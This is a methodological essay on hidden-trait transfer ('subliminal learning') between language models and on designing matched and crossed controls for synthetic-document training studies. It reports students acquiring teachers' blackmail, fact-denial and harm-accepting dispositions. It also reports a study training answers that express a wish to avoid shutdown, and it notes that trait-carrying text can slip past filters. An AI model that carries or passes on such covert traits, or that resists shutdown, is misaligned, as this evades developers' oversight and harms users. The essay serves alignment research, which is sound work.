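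The disparaging sentences made almost no difference to the gains and had little effect by themselves. After training on neutral paraphrases of them, the model chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, and eagles 13.5% of the time, compared with 14.0%. Neither change was significant, so repeated mentions of dolphins can't explain the gain. More surprisingly, thousands of insults didn't make dolphins less popular. Gisler and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing is a mechanical task that puts little pressure on preferences. Since each training example began with a request to paraphrase, the model could learn to reword an insult without learning to agree with it. Plain documents in a training experiment don't begin with such a request.

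The researchers checked whether the accepted paraphrases still showed the prompted teacher's affection for dolphins. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rejected only about 1 to 2% of them. The researchers then read the rejected ones from the disparaging sets and found seven softened or reversed dolphin sentences (0.3% of those accepted) and two eagle sentences (0.1%). They also searched for words that were more common in the prompted teachers' paraphrases. The word "wave" occurred five times in the dolphin set and once in the neutral set, but each use fitted its sentence. No human raters checked the paraphrases for faithfulness, and a faint difference in tone spread over 10,000 examples would be hard to find with these methods.

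The neutral result also may not extend to paraphrasers from other developers, which might have traits of their own to pass on. The neutral paraphraser was the same model as the student before training, so δ was zero and it had none.

### What a shared generator cancels

In the dolphin experiment, the same model paraphrased the same sentences under the same instructions in both arms. Only the system prompt differed, but the arms still differed by 19.1 points. So using the same generator in both arms can fail to isolate the target factor if the prompts differ.

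**What follows for matched controls is an inference**, because none of these studies compared documents that a generator had written from two different reference texts. Write h(m, p) for the hidden effect of text that model m writes under prompt p, and split it into a part a(m) from the model's standing traits and a part b(m, p) that the prompt induces. If the same model writes both corpora and the effects simply add, the hidden contribution to the difference between the arms is

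h(m, p₁) − h(m, p₀) = b(m, p₁) − b(m, p₀).

Traits that the generator always has cancel out when the two arms are compared. For example, a generator that is always cheerful produces cheerful text in both arms. Traits induced by the prompts cancel only if both prompts change the generator in the same way.

Hidden traits are a smaller worry when both arms go through a paraphraser with identical instructions. The source texts still differ, and a text about deception might affect how the paraphraser writes. But in the neutral condition, rewriting insults about dolphins did not noticeably change the student's preferences, which suggests that the source text has a much weaker influence than a system prompt.

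Hidden traits are a bigger worry for neutral documents that a generator writes from their own reference text, such as the handbook that Lowet and Kurzeja used in place of Claude's constitution. A model that has just read several pages about honesty might write a little differently about everything, even unrelated topics. If a student model learned some honesty from that manner of writing, researchers would attribute it to what the documents describe. This error matters less to a developer who will use the same pipeline than to a researcher interested in human-written documents.

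The size of the hidden part is hard to guess. The animal prompts were a few sentences long, repeated one preference and told the model to express it everywhere. A long document with many principles may not shift the activations in one constant direction, and if it doesn't, the account by Blank and colleagues would predict less transfer. The documents in the treatment arm also express the target factor openly, and the hidden signal may add little to that.

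A researcher can test this directly by adapting the paraphrase study. The generator would paraphrase the same unrelated sentences twice, once with the treatment arm's reference text in its prompt and once with the control arm's. The researcher would then train a separate model on each set of paraphrases. Since both sets have the same meaning, a reliable difference in the measured behaviour would have to come from the reference texts.

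The pipeline can also limit what the generator sees when it writes. One copy of the generator could read the reference text and plan each document, and a fresh copy could write it from the plan alone, with the same instructions in both arms. Researchers with access to the generator's token probabilities could also average them. *The Balloon Effect* resampled the marked tokens from the mean of the two teachers' distributions, and transfer fell to 6% of its usual level. This would be harder in a matched control, because the two documents are supposed to contain different words wherever the target factor appears.

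### How training settings and context change the effect

Most of these experiments trained LoRA adapters instead of the full model. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of adapters.

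That conclusion no longer holds. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak came from using the same learning rate for every rank, even though low ranks need a higher one. With the rate tuned separately, rank 1 gave the strongest transfer. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats in 87% of answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3%. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. The sequences had to be distinct, since 40 passes over 10,000 of them transferred the preference to high-rank adapters much less than two passes over 25,800. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning, in a much smaller model.

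Penalising the adapter for large changes to the model strengthened transfer. A model with a rank-128 adapter trained on 10,000 sequences named cats about 80% of the time with a penalty and never without one. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change to the model, and that a constrained student learns this change instead of memorising individual sequences.

Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their figures are closer to upper limits than to typical results. When they instead chose the rate that best predicted held-out text, as researchers normally would, student models still acquired preferences for cats and dolphins but hardly any for owls and dogs. Even so, neither full fine-tuning nor a large corpus is a safeguard in midtraining, which usually changes all the weights and uses a great deal of varied text.

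The trait also appears less often when the test prompt differs from the training prompt. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by identifying the model as Qwen. With a rank-32 adapter, the students named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, 19.9% with a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT, and 12.9% with an empty prompt. The preference largely disappeared when the researchers switched the adapter off only at the tokens of the word "Qwen".

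A similar mismatch occurs when a model trains on plain documents and then answers questions in a chat format, and this probably weakens any hidden trait. For the same reason, a test with one system prompt can miss a trait that would appear with another. Nief and colleagues also found that regenerating the numbers with a new random seed changed the results more than retraining on the same numbers did. Several training runs on one pair of corpora would not reveal the variation caused by regenerating the data.

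Hidden traits can pass through many kinds of text. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, transferred animal preferences in eight new tasks, including lists of names and minerals, common-sense reasoning and summaries of news stories. Of these tasks, summarizing is the closest to the rewriting that researchers use to make controls. Summaries from a teacher model that preferred whales led students to name whales almost every time, but summaries from one that preferred giraffes had no effect. In the two reasoning tasks, transfer was weak until the test questions also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

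Egan and colleagues also describe a way to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tuned one model separately on ten datasets from the same teacher and looked for the weight change that was most consistent across nine of the resulting models, since useful skills should vary more from task to task. Removing this change from the tenth model removed the animal preference, with little effect on task performance. A researcher who suspects that a reference text has affected a generator could use the same method, but it always returns some weight change, even when there is no hidden trait.

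### Transfer between model families

In number sequences, hidden traits pass almost only between copies of one model, so researchers can mostly avoid them by choosing a generator whose weights differ from the student's. Tang and colleagues measured how often students named the teacher's preferred animal. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students named it more often than any control student did, and their preference was typically 35.3 points above their own control's. When the two Pythia models had different starting weights and data order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, they were 14% and 2.5 points.

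Results with ordinary language are less reassuring. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) collected a teacher's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts and fine-tuned a model from another family on them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a teacher trained to count letters. The table also includes the largest of Feng and colleagues' number-sequence tests, which used a million sequences.

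| Trait | Teacher | Student | Without the teacher's text | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming cats (numbers) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | a few percent |
| Counting letters correctly | Qwen3.6-35B | Nemotron | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Blackmail in a test scenario | Gemma 4 31B | Nemotron 3 Super | 4.7% | 26% |
| Denying documented facts about China | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.2 3B | about 1% | about 35% |

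For comparison, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of answers after training on the same million sequences. The ability to count letters also passed from teacher to student within one model. A Qwen student improved by 16.8 points after training on its teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and by 32.5 points when training adapted only some of the weights.

The blackmail rate rose by about 21 points and the rate of denying facts by about 34. These increases are much larger than the typical effect of numbers between families, although Tang and colleagues' strongest single result between Pythia and OLMo was a gain of 18.9 points. In the China experiment, Conmy first removed every answer that a classifier flagged as sensitive, but this was only four of the 20,000, so the lying must have come from answers about other things. Conmy leaves open what those answers had in common. It could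 be, for example, general political content or a manner of handling awkward questions. Either would explain why another family's model could pick up the trait but not letter counting, since skill at counting letters has no obvious effect on the meaning of an answer about cooking.

Feng and colleagues found direct evidence of such leaks in a corpus released by Draganov and colleagues. The teacher model that generated the corpus had been told to love Catholicism, and filters had removed every reference they could detect. About one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A stricter judge rejected half of those answers but only 2% of the others, and students trained on a new corpus that had passed this judge named Catholicism about half as often. If a few loaded words in 0.5% of a corpus can matter this much, the softened sentences that Gisler and colleagues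 found in 0.3% of their dolphin paraphrases may not be negligible.

Removing suspicious material often fails to remove a trait. When Conmy deleted the 844 prompts that involved role-play, the student's blackmail rate stayed at 26%. Replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's answers cut it to 8.7%. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes the same pattern for two traits of Google's Gemini. The replacements may have taught the student to behave better, much as the refusals did in Luo and colleagues' experiment, so the drop in Conmy's experiment doesn't prove that the original role-play answers carried the trait.

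### Choosing an unrelated generator

Researchers often choose a generator unrelated to the model they will train. The kind of transfer in the theorem depends on whether the two models descend from the same pretrained weights, and the brand name is only a rough guide to that. The base and chat versions of one model share a starting point, but different sizes in the same model family do not. Tang and colleagues usually found only weak transfer through numbers between Pythia models of different sizes. An unrelated generator therefore removes most of the risk from signals that depend on one model's weights, including any that the prompts induce, but it does not remove traits that affect the meaning or tone of ordinary text.

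A matched control from the same generator controls for many of those remaining traits, because they are present in both arms. If a researcher instead trained one copy of Nemotron on farming documents written by Gemma 4 and another on ordinary web pages, a higher blackmail rate in the first copy might come from Gemma's habits rather than the farming content. Even with a matched control, a strong shared trait can distort the result. If the generator's text pushed both arms close to 100% blackmail, the target factor would have little room to raise the rate further.

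For a paraphrase control, an unprompted copy of the model under study has an advantage over an unrelated generator because it has no foreign traits to add. In the study by Gisler and colleagues, neutral paraphrases from such a copy barely changed preferences. Using a copy to write documents from two different reference texts would be risky, however, because a student seems to pick up prompt-induced traits most easily from a copy of itself.

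A further check that takes little compute is to test the generator for the behaviour under study with each reference text in its prompt. If its answers differ between reference texts, the prompts have changed the generator in a way that its documents might pass on. Matching answers don't rule this out, because generators that behave the same in a test can still write different text. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all showed the trait every time in a screening test, yet a filter for trait-related text kept 96.5% of one teacher's output and 1.5% of another's.

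## Varying the generator and assigning documents at random

Testing a generator for the behaviour under study can show that it has a trait, but not how much that trait changes a model trained on the generator's text. Measuring that effect requires at least one more generator. Researchers can instead avoid generators by using real documents.

### Crossing content with generator

In a crossed design, two generators each write a target corpus, which contains the target factor, and a neutral corpus. The researcher trains a separate copy of the model on each of the four corpora. **The scores in this example are invented.** Each score is the percentage of test questions on which a model picks a deceptive answer. The model scores 40 before any added training.

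| | Target documents | Neutral documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 62 | 50 | 12 |
| Generator B | 55 | 44 | 11 |
| Difference | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The content effect is 12 points when A writes both corpora and 11 when B does. The generator effect is 7 points for target documents and 6 for neutral ones, or 6.5 on average. The interaction is the amount by which the content effect depends on the generator:

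(62 − 50) − (55 − 44) = 1.

Without the neutral corpora, the researcher could only compare the target scores with the untrained model's 40, which gives gains of 22 and 15 points. These naive gains include the effect of training on neutral documents by the same generator, which is 10 points for A and 4 for B:

22 = 12 + 10 and 15 = 11 + 4.

The naive gains are therefore too large, and they make A's deception documents look much more effective than B's when the content effects are nearly equal. Using one generator for the target corpus and the other for the control would also be misleading, because A's target documents score 18 points above B's neutral ones, while B's target documents score only 5 points above A's neutral ones.

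A matched control from the same generator is enough to avoid these errors, and it needs only two training runs. The other two runs test whether the result holds for a different generator.

### When the generators disagree

If B's target documents had produced a score of 46 instead of 55, the content effect for B would be 2 points and the interaction 10. The average content effect would be 7, which describes neither generator. A researcher who used only A would report a strong effect and one who used only B almost none, although both had a properly matched control.

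A large interaction has several possible causes. B may have written weak target documents, perhaps with AI characters who confess by the end of every article. A may have added something to its target documents that it left out of the neutral ones, such as long passages justifying the deception. The scale can also create an interaction, because a score already near 0 or 100 can't move much further in that direction. The researcher can't distinguish these explanations from the four scores alone and would have to read the documents or have each generator rewrite the other's.

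Generator artifacts can distort the content effect even when the interaction is small. If both generators add a disclaimer whenever they write about deception, the disclaimer alters the content effect for both, and the interaction stays near zero. Shared artifacts like this are plausible because many developers train on similar web text and some train on other models' output.

Tice et al. and Baines et al. both used several generators within each corpus. Mixing generators makes a result less dependent on one model's habits, but it doesn't measure the effect of those habits. If A and B each wrote half of every corpus and their effects simply averaged, the original example would give scores of 58.5 and 47, a difference of 11.5 points, and the version with the large interaction would give 54 and 47, a difference of 7. Two generators with content effects of 7 each could also produce a difference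 of 7, so the researcher wouldn't know that the generators' content effects differed. Each generator's share of the documents also has to match between the arms. If A refuses to write many of the deception documents, B's share of the target corpus goes up.

### The same content from different generators

Most published comparisons vary the generator but not the target factor, so they can measure the generator's effect but not whether it depends on the content. That effect is often modest on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), four models rephrased web text with the same prompt, and models trained on the results scored 3.4 to 4.4 points above a baseline of 45.5%. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that a very weak generator produced no useful rephrasings, but that larger generators stopped helping beyond a certain size.

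Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, used eleven generator configurations to rewrite 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports as textbook chapters, blog posts and forum answers. Models trained on these rewrites scored 38.5 to 40.5% on facts from the originals, while models trained on paraphrases scored 37.7%. Lee and colleagues describe the results as stable across generators, but the 2-point range is about as large as the gain over paraphrases (0.8 to 2.8 points). Some of the variation may come from the amount of text, since generators that wrote more, and whose text therefore needed less repetition, tended to give better results.

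They also tried human-written explanations from the web. The benefit again grew with the size of the trained model, as it had with generated explanations, but this test covered only two documents. *From Data to Device* (2026) compares generated and original text on a much larger scale, for a German language model. Training on rephrased versions of mediocre web pages worked about as well as training on better original pages. But the two sets of pages had different content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the author.

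A stronger generator doesn't necessarily produce better training data. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), several teachers answered the same prompts, and students trained on their answers scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a test of learning from context, with the strongest teacher's student scoring lowest.

Niklaus and colleagues provide a real example of a large interaction, though it involves document type rather than a target factor like deception. They had small and large versions of Gemma 3 either continue or summarise good web pages, then trained a model on each set of texts. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

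| Generator | Continuations | Summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 13.73 | 13.02 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.79 | 11.54 | 3.25 |

The choice between continuing and summarising matters a lot with the large generator but hardly seems to matter with the small one. The interaction was 2.54 points. Scores in repeated runs on a related mixture had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, which would give the interaction a standard error of about 0.4, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. With low-quality source pages, it was only 0.85 points.

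### Generator effects on behaviour

Generators can have a much larger effect on behaviour than on benchmark scores. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when pursuing a goal, and another to avoid them. Both copies answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly. They then trained other models on the answers and tested them on scenarios where an AI agent must choose between its objective and people's safety.

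Granite 4.1 8B, which comes from a different model family, avoided harm in 51.5% of scenarios after training on the cautious teacher's answers and 28.1% after training on the other teacher's. The training questions had nothing to do with safety. Using a generator from another family didn't prevent the teacher's disposition from passing to the student. Teachers based on Mistral Small, however, made little difference to Granite. Two ordinary generators would also probably differ less than teachers trained to have opposite dispositions.

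Tang and Yen then had three other models reword both teachers' answers, pairing each teacher with each paraphraser. The table shows the change in Granite's harm avoidance from its untrained level, in percentage points.

| Paraphraser | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +29.44 | 22.19 |
| Ministral 8B | +3.10 | +17.80 | 14.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | +8.68 | +15.98 | 7.30 |

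The difference between the teachers appeared with every paraphraser, but it was three times as large with Qwen as with Granite. The first column also shows that the untrained model can be a misleading baseline. Reworded answers from the harm-accepting teacher made Granite more cautious than it was before training, but less cautious than the other teacher's answers did.

The paraphraser sometimes mattered more than the teacher. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the unmodified teacher's answers, its harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points if Ministral had reworded them and rose by 18.6 if Granite had. Part of this 33-point gap may come from differences in the questions, because Tang and Yen dropped those whose answers the paraphraser had spoiled. Even so, the gap suggests that an experiment with a paraphrase control should try more than one paraphraser.

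de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, crossed two stages of authorship. Either GPT-4.1 or the student model, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote answers that expressed concern for animals or a wish to avoid being shut down. Either model then rewrote the answers to make the reasons more explicit. They trained three students for each combination. Whoever had written the first version, rewrites by GPT-4.1 strengthened the trait more than rewrites by the student, but they also lowered scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

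The damage seems to depend on how much the text differs from the student's own writing. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA scores, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the student's own. In a separate single-run test on Qwen3-32B, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed in answers to 2,956 unrelated prompts. The trained model scored 71.7% on GPQA when Qwen had written those answers and 38.9% when Sonnet had, partly because it often failed to give a final answer. Its rate of harmful actions in test scenarios was about 1% in both cases, so an experiment that measured only harmful actions would have missed the generator's effect.

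Their study also includes something close to a neutral control, in which a model kept each answer's recommendation but replaced the trait-related reasons with practical ones. For animal welfare, GPT-4.1 wrote both versions. For self-preservation, GPT-4.1 wrote the target version and GPT-5.4 mini wrote the control, so the two versions differ in generator as well as content. The study would have had a full content-by-generator design if the student model had also written both versions.

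### Letting a coin decide

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used real documents and almost entirely avoided generators. They wanted to know how much a model's predictions of a document change after the model trains on it. They collected mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. Within each source, they grouped documents of similar length, ranked them by how well the model already predicted them, and paired neighbours in the ranking. This gave 7,814 pairs. They randomly chose one document from each pair for training and held out the other.

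They then repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with the chosen documents. Their control was the developer's published run, which used the same data in the same order except for those replacements. Another 7,053 documents from the same sources were in neither run and served as a background set.

For a document d, let L(d) be the average log-probability that a model gives to each of its tokens. The document's gain is

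τ(d) = L(d) under the treated model − L(d) under the control model.

The estimated effect is the average, over all pairs, of the trained document's gain minus its partner's gain. Matching makes the two documents similar in source, length and difficulty. Because a coin flip decides which one is trained on, any other difference, such as subject or style, is equally likely to favour the trained document or its partner, and averages out over many pairs.

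The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that the researchers had checked for earlier copies in the training data. A single exposure raised the log-probability by 0.0221 per token, which makes each token about 2.2% more likely. The trained document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

Documents the model had never seen also became more predictable. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 per token, and those in the background set gained 0.0440. Both gains were larger than the 0.0232 difference between trained arXiv papers and their partners. Training on some papers had evidently helped the model predict others. Across all sources, ignoring the partners would have roughly doubled the estimated effect of exposure.

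The effect is clear on average but weak for any one document. The standard test identified only 3.8% of the trained documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones, but 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. It faded as training continued, but 89% of what remained at the end of midtraining survived fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

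Random assignment balances differences that exist before the assignment, but not ones that the researcher introduces afterwards, such as a difference in text format. In one group of pairs, the trained papers came from LaTeX source files, while their partners had text extracted from PDFs. The control model had trained on neither, yet its predictions separated them with an AUROC of 0.84. When Banaei and colleagues scored both papers in the same format, the AUROC fell to about 0.48. Random assignment would also not help if a generator rewrote only the documents chosen for training.

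### Exposure to a document or to a theme

The coin-flip design tests the effects of exposure, such as whether training on a particular article makes the model better at predicting it. It does not measure what a model learns from a theme that runs through thousands of articles.

Suppose a researcher sorts 2,000 real articles about deceptive AIs into 1,000 pairs and flips a coin to decide which article in each pair to train on. If the model learns something general about deceptive AIs, it will predict both the trained and held-out articles better, and comparing them within pairs will largely subtract this improvement. Banaei and colleagues had good reason to remove such shared learning, but someone studying the theme wants to measure it.

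Every document also has its own gain, so one treated model and one control model provide thousands of comparisons. But each training run gives only one rate of deception, because a tendency to deceive belongs to the whole model.

To study the theme, the researcher has to train one model on text that has it and another on text that doesn't. *Small edits, large models* (2026) does this with real text, training one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on 118 Wikipedia sections about animal welfare and another on 118 control sections. This comparison uses no generator, but the animal welfare sections may also differ from the controls in vocabulary, sources and tone. The researcher can randomly assign which sections a model reads, but not which sections are about animal welfare. Fong and Grimmer's campaign advertisements have the same problem.

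### What the extra arms cost

A crossed design with two generators needs four training runs, and each additional generator adds two more. Tice and colleagues estimated the cost of training one of their models from scratch at $35,000, so four runs would cost $140,000. Four synthetic corpora as large as their aligned one would add about $11,000. Adding the documents only at the end of training would make the runs much cheaper.

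The coin-flip design normally needs two runs, one treated and one control. Banaei and colleagues had to midtrain only the treated model, because OLMo's developer had already published the control along with its starting checkpoint and data order. They also used a second published run with a different random seed to check that variation between runs was small for their measurements.

Behavioural experiments usually need repeated runs, because models trained on the same corpus with different random seeds can score differently. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the researcher trains r models on each of the four corpora, the standard errors are

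- σ/√r for the average content effect
- 2σ/√r for the interaction.

De la Fuente and Conmy's three runs of one training recipe varied by about 2.5 points on GPQA. With σ = 2.5 and one run per corpus, the average content effect in the original invented example would be 11.5 ± 4.9 points (95% interval), and the interaction would be 1 ± 9.8 points. The researcher could be confident that the content had an effect, but not that the effect was similar for both generators.

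Detecting small effects takes far more runs. An 80% chance of detecting a content effect of 2 points at the 5% significance level would take about 49 runs in total. The total is the same whether the researcher trains about 25 models per arm with one generator or about 12 per corpus with two, provided the variation between runs is the same. So a researcher who plans many repeats can divide them between two generators with little extra work and also learn how much the generator matters. Detecting an interaction of 2 points would take four times as many runs.

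Few researchers can afford this for every comparison. Even Niklaus and colleagues, who did 72 repeated runs, used documents from only one generator in those runs, and they describe repeating every comparison as prohibitively expensive. Some repeats should also use freshly generated corpora, because regenerating the text can change the results.

Some of the noise comes from the tests rather than from training, and this noise is easier to reduce. De la Fuente and Conmy found an apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points in harmful behaviour between two models they tested in separate sessions. When they tested both in the same session, the gap shrank to 0.2 points.
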